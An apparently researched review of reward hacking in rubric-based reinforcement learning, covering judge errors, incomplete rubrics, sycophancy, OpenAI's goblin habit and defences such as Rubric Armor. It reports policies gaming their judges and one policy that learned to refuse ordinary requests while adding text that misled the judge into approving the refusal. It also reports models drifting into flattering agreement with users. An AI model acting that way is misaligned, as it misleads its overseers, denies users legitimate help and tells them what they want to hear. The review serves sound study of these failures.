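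Judge errors and incomplete rubrics both lead to reward hacking, but a better judge can fix only the first. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026), a Scale AI study, measures the two separately.

### Credit for criteria that were not met

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided reference scores by marking the same responses on the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

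Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. The researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by rubric weight, that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_c w_c N_c J_c}{\sum_c w_c N_c}$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$, $N_c$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_c$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the whole panel rejects only the 5-point credit, the rate is 5/10, or 50%.

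| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

The rate starts at 39%, even though the judge wrongly credits only about 10% of all the medical criteria it marks, because the untrained policy meets fewer than a third of the criteria. The judge therefore has many chances to credit an unmet criterion and few to credit a met one. The rate should fall as the policy improves, but it rose, which suggests that the policy was learning to write what the judge wrongly accepts. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

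Training with the weak judge helped at first. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450 while the training reward stayed high. On HealthBench, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% at step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper says a quarter). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and kept nearly all of its gain. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests varying the rubric during training as a remedy, also finds that policies learn to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses.

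The figures for the strong judge are less certain than those for the weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with human experts, and in medicine the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did (80.2 on macro-F1, against 79.7 to 80.9). When the strong judge and the panel disagree, the panel may therefore be wrong. The weak judge scored 76.3, so its disagreements with the panel are more likely to be its own errors. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections, but this assumes that those rejections are correct. They also ran each setting only once.

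Mathematics avoids this uncertainty because the right answer is known. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics problems, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, no policy's accuracy rose by more than 4 points, although the judges accepted a growing share of answers in every pairing where this was recorded. In the worst case, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Training with rewards for correct answers instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so for that policy the problem was the judge, not the training recipe. The smaller policy gained little even with correct rewards.

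Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones before training were exploited less in the end. Larger judges were also exploited less than smaller ones in the same model family, but size was a poor predictor across families. Three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. The wrong answers that were accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong sum in the last line.

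### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds:

- **Partial credit (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts and the response meets only some of them, such as recommending a private talk without saying why.
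- **Implied content (34.6%).** The judge credits something that the response never states. For example, it might assume that "sort it out soon" means agreeing on a date for the rent.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The response covers the right topic but not the required point, such as mentioning the tenancy agreement without saying what it requires.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The paper concludes that the errors reflect basic limits of checking responses against rubrics. The consistent mix may be partly an effect of the categories, which are broad enough to fit most ways of marking too generously. Clearer instructions probably wouldn't remove the errors, since the prompt already told the judges to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing.

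On subjective tasks, it is harder to tell when a judge is wrong to credit implied content. A condolence letter can express sympathy without stating it, and some readers would prefer that. A panel that requires explicit statements would count such a letter as exploitation.

### Knowing when to stop

The training reward doesn't show when a policy has stopped improving. In both runs with the weak judge, the reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, long after the reference score had levelled off. Running a panel of frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues use a signal that needs only the policy, which they call the self-internalization gap.

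At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's system prompt and sample ten responses to each test prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds the same text with the rubric in view and without it:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If a response averages −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, its gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative, because the policy generated the text with the rubric in its context. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric.

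This works as a signal because the responses written with the rubric were good throughout. Even the untrained model had a medical reference score of 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without it. The model could already meet most of the criteria, and training mainly had to teach it to anticipate them.

Within each run, the gap closely followed the reference score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Some correlation is expected because both tend to rise during training. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, since in all four runs the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the highest reference score. With the weak judge, this happened mid-training, and the gap then stalled or widened again.

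In the medical runs with the weak judge and three sizes of policy, training for too long did only modest harm as measured by the reference score. Stopping when the training reward was highest lowered that score by 0.45 to 1.81%, compared with at most 0.13% when stopping at the smallest gap.

The gap can't reveal an incomplete rubric, because its target is responses written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until near the end of training, but when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model to the trained one.

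### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final policy from that run with the original model on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. (The paper's detailed counts, which leave out ties, give 86.3% and 82.2%.) Without the rubric, the panel also rated each response from 1 to 7:

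| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding something, such as false statements, carried only 8.6%. Listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble is much harder than listing the facts it should contain. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

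This evidence is correlational, because nobody changed the balance of the criteria and retrained to see whether responses stayed short and accurate. Longer responses contained more wrong claims, but mainly because they contained more claims. Responses that met more presence criteria also had more errors, but not a higher proportion of wrong claims.

This matters because, under the panel's instructions, the correctness rating depended on the number of errors, and a long list with several mistakes should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Different instructions might have weakened the panel's preference for the original model, but the choice of instructions would hardly explain a drop of almost three points in conciseness.

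On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the study's own prompts. A likelier explanation than the paper's is that responses to HealthBench prompts grew less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. The paper suggests that HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid. But those rubrics can't explain the smaller drop, because the policy never trained on them and the panel didn't see them when it gave these ratings.

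A stronger judge reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. In ratings by GPT-5.4, one member of the panel, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

A rubric can also reward the wrong thing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) had models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question asked for the exact probability that a drug prevents an infection, although the evidence included no prevention trials. The rubric gave full credit for answering zero, so an unsupported answer scored 100 and an honest one scored 36. Across 11 models, 8 to 26% of rubrics scored a dishonest answer at least as highly as an honest one. These rates depend heavily on the procedure used to check for dishonesty. On a harder subset, changing only that procedure moved one model's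 rate from 33% to 76%. The study trained no policy on these rubrics, so it shows only that the weakness exists.

Medicine and science are only partly subjective, and much of the rubric weight in the Scale AI study was for stating specific facts. Incomplete rubrics could well be a bigger problem for letters of condolence. A rubric can give points for a shared memory and an offer of help, but it can hardly list every way a letter might sound false.

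### When the reference judge is fooled too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a broader mix of requests, many with no single right answer. They trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then used the small judges' scores as GRPO rewards and kept the larger model for reference scores.

Judges that gave a score without reasoning first all led to reward hacking, at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The training reward climbed towards its maximum while the reference score eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the reference model slightly raised its agreement with that model, but the policy still exploited the judge.

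A policy trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The judges had seemed to solve the problem, because the reference score kept rising along with the training reward. The researchers discovered the behavior when they read the responses, and found it in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, also beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. Gemini 2.5 scored lower on the same test.

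The reasoning judges had learned from the reference model's written reasoning, so they may have picked up its weaknesses. Reasoning judges trained without that reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking, and the reference score fell. But inherited weaknesses can't be the whole explanation, because the responses also fooled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training.

A panel of judges from three model families, like Scale AI's, should be harder to fool, but it isn't immune. The exploit also took time to develop, and the reference score began to climb quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps, whereas the Scale AI runs ended before step 500. Someone who read a few dozen of the late responses would have noticed the refusals.

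### Adding a known bias to a judge

A real judge has several biases at once, and on open-ended tasks nobody knows the true quality of a response. This makes it hard to say when hacking began or which bias caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by adding one known bias to an otherwise ordinary judge. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

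$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the normal rubric score, between 0 and 1, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response. The four features were particular words, a polite or reassuring tone, a fixed three-part format, and praise for the response itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical conversations, which makes eight settings.

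Hacking appeared in six of them. The two exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy seldom produced those features. The researchers dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses containing the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result.

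| Training data | Added bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
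| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, so its odds were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones. Features with low ratios took much longer to become common.

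The reward formula helps explain this. On average, responses with the feature earn 0.5 more reward than those without it, plus the difference in their clean scores. If self-praising responses have clean scores 0.2 lower, their lead shrinks to 0.3, while a polite closing that doesn't lower the clean score keeps the full 0.5. But with only six cases, the odds ratio may not be the real cause. A feature's initial frequency could matter as much, and the paper doesn't separate the two. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 also moved the onset for particular words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70.

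After onset, the feature usually spread quickly, appearing in at least 40% more of the responses within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, and a larger bonus didn't speed it up. The three-part format may be hard for a small model to write. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95%.

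The benchmark scores in the table come from IFBench, a test of following instructions, for the VerInstruct runs and from HealthBench for the others. Self-praise, the bias that took longest to emerge, lowered scores the most. The self-praising policies scored 9.6 points lower on IFBench and 11.3 points lower on HealthBench than those trained on the clean reward, and both scored below the untrained model (31.7 and 42.8). WritingBench scores also fell in every hacked run. Arena-Hard scores often didn't reveal the problem, and the self-praising VerInstruct policy even scored higher than the cleanly trained one (10.5 against 8.5). The Arena-Hard judge may reward some of the same features.

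A bonus worth half the quality scale is a large bias, so hacking may take longer with an ordinary judge. The features were also easy to recognise, but a bias toward flattery, for example, may be harder to detect from a judge's scores.

### Finding the onset in training logs

Because CHERRL records when hacking began, Wang, Hao and colleagues could use it to test detectors. Their detection agent is a language model that reads the prompts, rubrics, responses and total rewards in the training log. It isn't given the clean scores or told which bias the researchers added. It compares early and late responses, proposes a feature the policy may be exploiting, measures how often it appears at different steps, and narrows down when the increase began.

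With Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, the agent's onset estimates were off by an average of 20 steps over the six hacked runs. Most of the error came from the format run, where it estimated step 383 and the reference onset was step 301. The format spread so gradually in that run that the different thresholds put the onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps with the same model and 45 to 70 with Claude models. A simpler monitor that checked 16 fixed steps separately detected no hacking in three of the six runs. The detection agent cost about five cents per run.

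The scored test included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. The agent also read the logs after training, when late responses made the exploited feature obvious. A warning during training would have to rely on much weaker evidence. The agent's diagnosis was sometimes wrong even when its timing was close. On the HealthBench run that rewarded a polite tone, its timing was off by seven steps, but it blamed padding with comments about the response instead of the tone. Someone who used that diagnosis to repair the judge could fix the wrong thing.

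### Predicting which errors a policy will find

It would be better to know before training which of a judge's errors the policy will exploit. Testing the judge alone isn't enough, because a policy can't exploit an error that its own responses never trigger. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

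Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards to expect per training step from a given response pattern. It equals $N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$, where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In one run with 256 responses per step, the policy produced one pattern 2.1% of the time and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.6% of responses, so its exposure was 1.4. The policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first.

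Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy and seven judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. They studied 14 response patterns that contain no real solution but that some judges accept. The policy almost never produced these patterns by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples containing them at different rates. The policy then exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. Exposure identified the first pattern exploited in all 12 runs, while the false positive rate alone identified it in six and the pattern's frequency in the policy's responses alone identified it in two.

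The researchers then started from new checkpoints with only two patterns added, in at most 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their predictions before training. They chose the pairs so that one pattern had higher exposure and the other had either a higher false positive rate or a higher frequency. Exposure correctly predicted the outcome in all six runs. It also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin, because the policy needed a few hundred undeserved rewards before its use of a pattern rose sharply.

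In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a judge's general accuracy poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. Policies exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the other in only one. Wang found that better judges were exploited less, but Wang's policies exploited ordinary wrong solutions, which an accuracy test includes. The patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied are so rare in normal responses that such a test hardly measures them.

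Every case of exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the untrained policy solved only once or twice in eight attempts. This is partly because GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly. In a group of eight responses, each accepted response gets an advantage of 1.62 if the judge accepts two and 0.54 if it accepts six. Most honest attempts at a hard prompt fail, so an exploit that the judge accepts is one of only a few successes and gets a large advantage. In the experiments, an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones.

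An accepted exploit gets a larger advantage on hard prompts than on easy ones, and the difference widens when rejected exploits are counted too. Suppose a judge accepts an exploit 61% of the time. On hard prompts, where the judge accepts about 21% of all responses, the exploit is more likely to earn reward than an honest attempt. On easy prompts, where it accepts about 64%, the exploit does slightly worse than the average response, so GRPO gradually suppresses it. Even without dividing by the standard deviation, a step Dr. GRPO drops, an accepted exploit would get about twice the advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones. Leaving out the hardest prompts would reduce the risk, but it would also remove the groups in which GRPO learns most from a rare good response.

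Exposure predicts only the first pattern that a policy exploits. In three of the six runs with two added patterns, the policy later began exploiting the other pattern, which had replaced the first by the end. When the researchers repeated two runs with the exploited pattern blocked, the policy began exploiting a different one only 10 to 20 steps later than before.

The evidence comes from one small policy, problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that the researchers had deliberately taught the policy. The method would be harder to apply to advice or fiction, where there is no correct answer to show which responses the judge wrongly accepted. A trainer could still sample responses from the starting policy, have people mark some of them, and look for features that are common and overrated by the judge. This check would miss any feature that the marked sample doesn't contain. It would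 probably have missed the refusals in Liu, Yu and colleagues' runs, because they took hundreds of training steps to emerge.

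## Flattery and habits of style learned from rewards

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is boycotting her sister's wedding because her sister didn't choose her as a bridesmaid. She adds that the family is upset, but that she had to stand up for herself. One response might sympathise and tell her she was right. Another might sympathise just as warmly but, instead of agreeing, warn her that she could regret the boycott.

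Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement (adopting the user's position) from praise (evaluating the user or their work positively). A response could praise a user's courage and still advise against their plan. In practice, it is hard to reward warmth, tone or fit to the user without also rewarding agreement.

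### How a reward for warmth favours agreement

This can happen even when the judge measures warmth perfectly. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to the woman. Four agree with her warmly, three disagree coldly and one disagrees warmly. If warm responses earn 1 and cold ones 0, each warm response gets an advantage of 0.72 and each cold one −1.21. The advantages add up to 2.90 for the four agreeing responses and −2.90 for the four disagreeing ones. The update therefore favours agreement, although the reward did not depend on it. The problem would disappear if the policy's disagreeing responses were warm as often as its agreeing ones.

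Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general condition for an idealised version of RLHF. Let $p$ be the share of the original model's responses that agree with the user, and $\Delta$ the mean reward of those responses minus the mean reward of the rest. With a strong KL penalty $\beta$, training changes the share that agree by approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

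In the wedding example, $p$ is 0.5 and $\Delta$ is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so agreement rises. Agreement falls if $\Delta$ is negative and hardly changes if the model almost never agrees at the start. With a weaker penalty, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can matter more than the average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 responses that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the responses that accepted the mistake had the higher mean reward. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses then increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. The reward models therefore favoured correction more often than not, but these questions had known answers, unlike questions about a family quarrel.

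Models also seem to associate warmth with agreement before any reward is involved. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot responses in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on these responses, using supervised training rather than GRPO. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Training three of the models on a cold, direct style caused no comparable loss, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn this pattern from human writing, because people often soften the truth to be kind.

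Model judges may also have difficulty telling empathy from sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found a consistent link between how sycophantic and how empathetic a chatbot seems. If model judges also associate the two, they will give some credit for agreeing with the user when they score a criterion such as "shows empathy".

### When agreement is appropriate

Agreeing with users is often appropriate, since they are often right and are entitled to their own tastes. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses what users believe, want or think of themselves when it should have corrected them, added a caveat or kept its position.

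Their grader, a language model, first uses reference information about how well supported the user's claim is. A claim can be valid, partly valid, refuted, unsupported, contested, based on faith or values, or about a private experience that nobody else can verify. The grader then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a separate error, called inappropriate pushback.

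One message can call for both agreement and disagreement. In an example from the study, a landlord ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to use several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. A good response sympathises with the tenant's anger but challenges the plan, which amounts to posting fake reviews, and suggests one honest, documented review instead.

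Sympathy can also gradually turn into agreement. *Position* (2026) describes reports of frightened users whose beliefs grew increasingly detached from reality, while their chatbots kept affirming those beliefs instead of offering ordinary explanations. The Meta grader treats most private experiences as plausible, but labels a claim as distorted if it has features that would concern a mental health professional.

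Three of the Meta researchers labelled 299 responses by hand, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92% of them. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a response that the majority had accepted. It is therefore somewhat too strict, and comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't extend to advice, taste or values where no reference information is available. This excludes many subjective tasks, such as advising the woman on whether to go to the wedding.

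Human preference data can teach sycophancy, but it doesn't always do so. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, but the difference was often largest where the user was right. When the user made a wrong moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but 2.3 points against agreement in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values.

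### Rubrics for supportiveness

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then tested whether a judge's rubric can teach inappropriate agreement. They started with a catalogue of 3,602 values and groups of values from real conversations with AI models, and narrowed it down in four steps:

1. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each value was to make a policy sycophantic if a judge gave it too much weight. 2,072 values scored at least 3 out of 5.
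2. The researchers kept the 200 that best combined a high rating with frequent use in conversation.
3. For each of these, Claude predicted which of two responses a judge who strongly prioritised the value would prefer. It did this in 20 scenarios, each with one sycophantic response and one appropriate one. For 90 values, it picked the sycophantic response at least 85% of the time.
4. From the top 50, the researchers chose 20 that differed in meaning, including supportiveness, empathy, courtesy and social harmony.

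Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one that emphasised it and one that suppressed it by rewarding its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric that emphasised supportiveness favoured responses that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user's position. Its counterpart rewarded honest, critical assessment. The rubric for social harmony went further and rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

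The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each of the 40 rubrics, and once more with a neutral judge. Each prompt had eight rollouts, which GPT-OSS-120B scored from 1 to 5. They then tested every policy on about 3,300 new messages designed to invite agreement:

| Judge's rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value (average of 20 runs) | 39.88% |
| Neutral (one run) | 37.89% |
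| Suppresses the value (average of 20 runs) | 36.93% |

The gap in agreement between emphasised and suppressed rubrics was 0.34 percentage points at step 10, 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. It grew about as much in the second half of training as in the first, so a longer run might have widened it further. About two-thirds of the final gap came from the emphasised rubrics raising agreement above the neutral level, and the rest from the suppressed rubrics lowering agreement below it.

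A gap of 2.95 points is small, considering how openly some of the rubrics rewarded agreement, but its consistency is more convincing. By the end, the emphasised rubric had produced more inappropriate agreement than its counterpart for each of the 20 values. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

However, the researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to show the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. Emphasising "self-expression" increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising "data responsibility" reduced it. The direction depended on which rubric was worded to reward going along with the user's beliefs, and for data responsibility this was the suppressed one. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn agreement from a rubric that rewards it, but not how often rubrics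 in real use reward agreement. It also used only one small model.

These biases came from a model's ordinary attempt to define a pleasant quality, unlike those that researchers deliberately add to a judge to study reward hacking. Anyone who asks a model for a rubric on supportiveness should check whether a response that warmly corrects the user could earn full marks.

### A user profile in the prompt

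The Meta study also found a larger effect that has nothing to do with training. The researchers gave 14 existing models the same kind of message with and without a one-paragraph description of the user. The users were synthetic personas from PersonaMem-v2. Nobody updated the models' parameters, so any difference came from the added context:

| Context before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
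|---|---|
| Profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long conversation about science and code | +2.42 |
| Long conversation about science and code only | −1.45 |

The user's profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile made little difference. The effect is probably smaller for real users, because a model had written each message to exploit a detail about the persona that made disagreement awkward, such as expertise in an unrelated field, and the matching profile confirmed that detail.

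Comparing the 6.97 points with the 2.95 from GRPO also wouldn't show which cause is stronger, because the first figure comes from testing a profile against no profile across 14 models, and the second from testing two opposing rubrics on one small model.

### Users who want to hear that they are right

A reward for fit to the user can also come directly from the user's reaction, but some users react best to agreement. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what a model learns when trained with GRPO on a mixture of users who react this way and users who don't. It used the reward from *RLVER* (2025), in which a language model plays a user and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each response. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward. The score is a language model's judgement, although *RLVER* calls these rewards verifiable.

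In the standard set of simulated users, 24.6% want to hear that they did nothing wrong, a goal hidden from the policy. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 0 to 50% and trained Qwen2.5-7B with each mixture. They then tested the policies on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault.

Before training, the model told 34% of the posters at fault that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate almost unchanged, and each 10-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The trained model also endorsed more of the posters who were not at fault and distinguished between the two groups as well as before, so it had become more willing to agree with posters in general.

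Asking the model for honesty hardly reduced the rise in flattery. In the runs where 24.6% or 50% of users sought validation, the model's endorsement of posters who were at fault rose by 12.7 points for ordinary posts and by 11.1 points when the poster asked it to say directly if they were wrong.

GRPO's groups help explain this. Each group contained four conversations with the same simulated user. If that user wanted validation, the more agreeable conversations earned higher rewards. Other users could have rewarded a challenge, but the policy rarely challenged anyone, so their groups seldom contained a challenge to reinforce. The opening message also showed little about what the user wanted.

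When Zhang and colleagues told the policy each user's goal during training, it learned to endorse at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. Among at-fault posters who didn't want validation, it endorsed fewer than the original model did. This fits what users ask for, but it isn't clearly better. Endorsement was no more closely related to fault than before training, and a model can comfort someone without saying who was right.

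The study used simulated users and mainly one model, and the size of the effect varied between runs. But it changed only the mix of users, so it is good evidence that the mix caused the effect.

### Goblins

Rewards for style can also produce habits unrelated to agreement. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit was easy to miss because a single goblin in an answer was harmless.

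ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt instructed the model to act as a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explained part of this difference.

To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm, so the case may not have involved GRPO. The same thing could happen under GRPO, though, because it also reinforces whatever the higher-scoring responses to a prompt have in common.

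OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred. The parallel rise supports this but doesn't prove it, since another part of training could have affected both settings. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal, agreement stayed closer to its intended setting, perhaps because other users' reactions favored different behavior. Creature words, by contrast, probably reduced the reward little in any setting.

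Reused outputs may have spread the habit further. Developers often use a model's responses from reinforcement learning as data for supervised fine-tuning. If many of those responses mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them without the original reward. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It doesn't report a training run without those examples, so how much they contributed is unknown.

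OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

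## Defences that change the rubric or the judge

OpenAI removed the reward behind the goblins only after the habit had spread. Other researchers have tried to make rubric rewards harder to exploit from the start, by changing the rubric or how the judge gives credit. Mahmoud and colleagues found that using a stronger judge reduced hacking but didn't prevent it. Averaging several judges helps little when they make the same mistakes.

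### Attacking the rubric before training

Suppose a user asks how to talk to a neighbour whose dog barks all night. A rubric might require a polite tone, an opening line and a next step if the barking continues. A response could meet all three criteria and still give bad advice, such as ringing the doorbell at 3 a.m.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training starts. For each prompt, their method repeats these steps:

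1. An attacker model writes a complete response that should meet every criterion but fail the user, and describes the defect.
2. The judge marks the response. The attack continues only if every criterion passes.
3. Another model, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric.
5. The revision stands if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model finds the other valid criteria intact.

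The process stops after seven rounds, or after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision. It mainly addresses missing and vague criteria.

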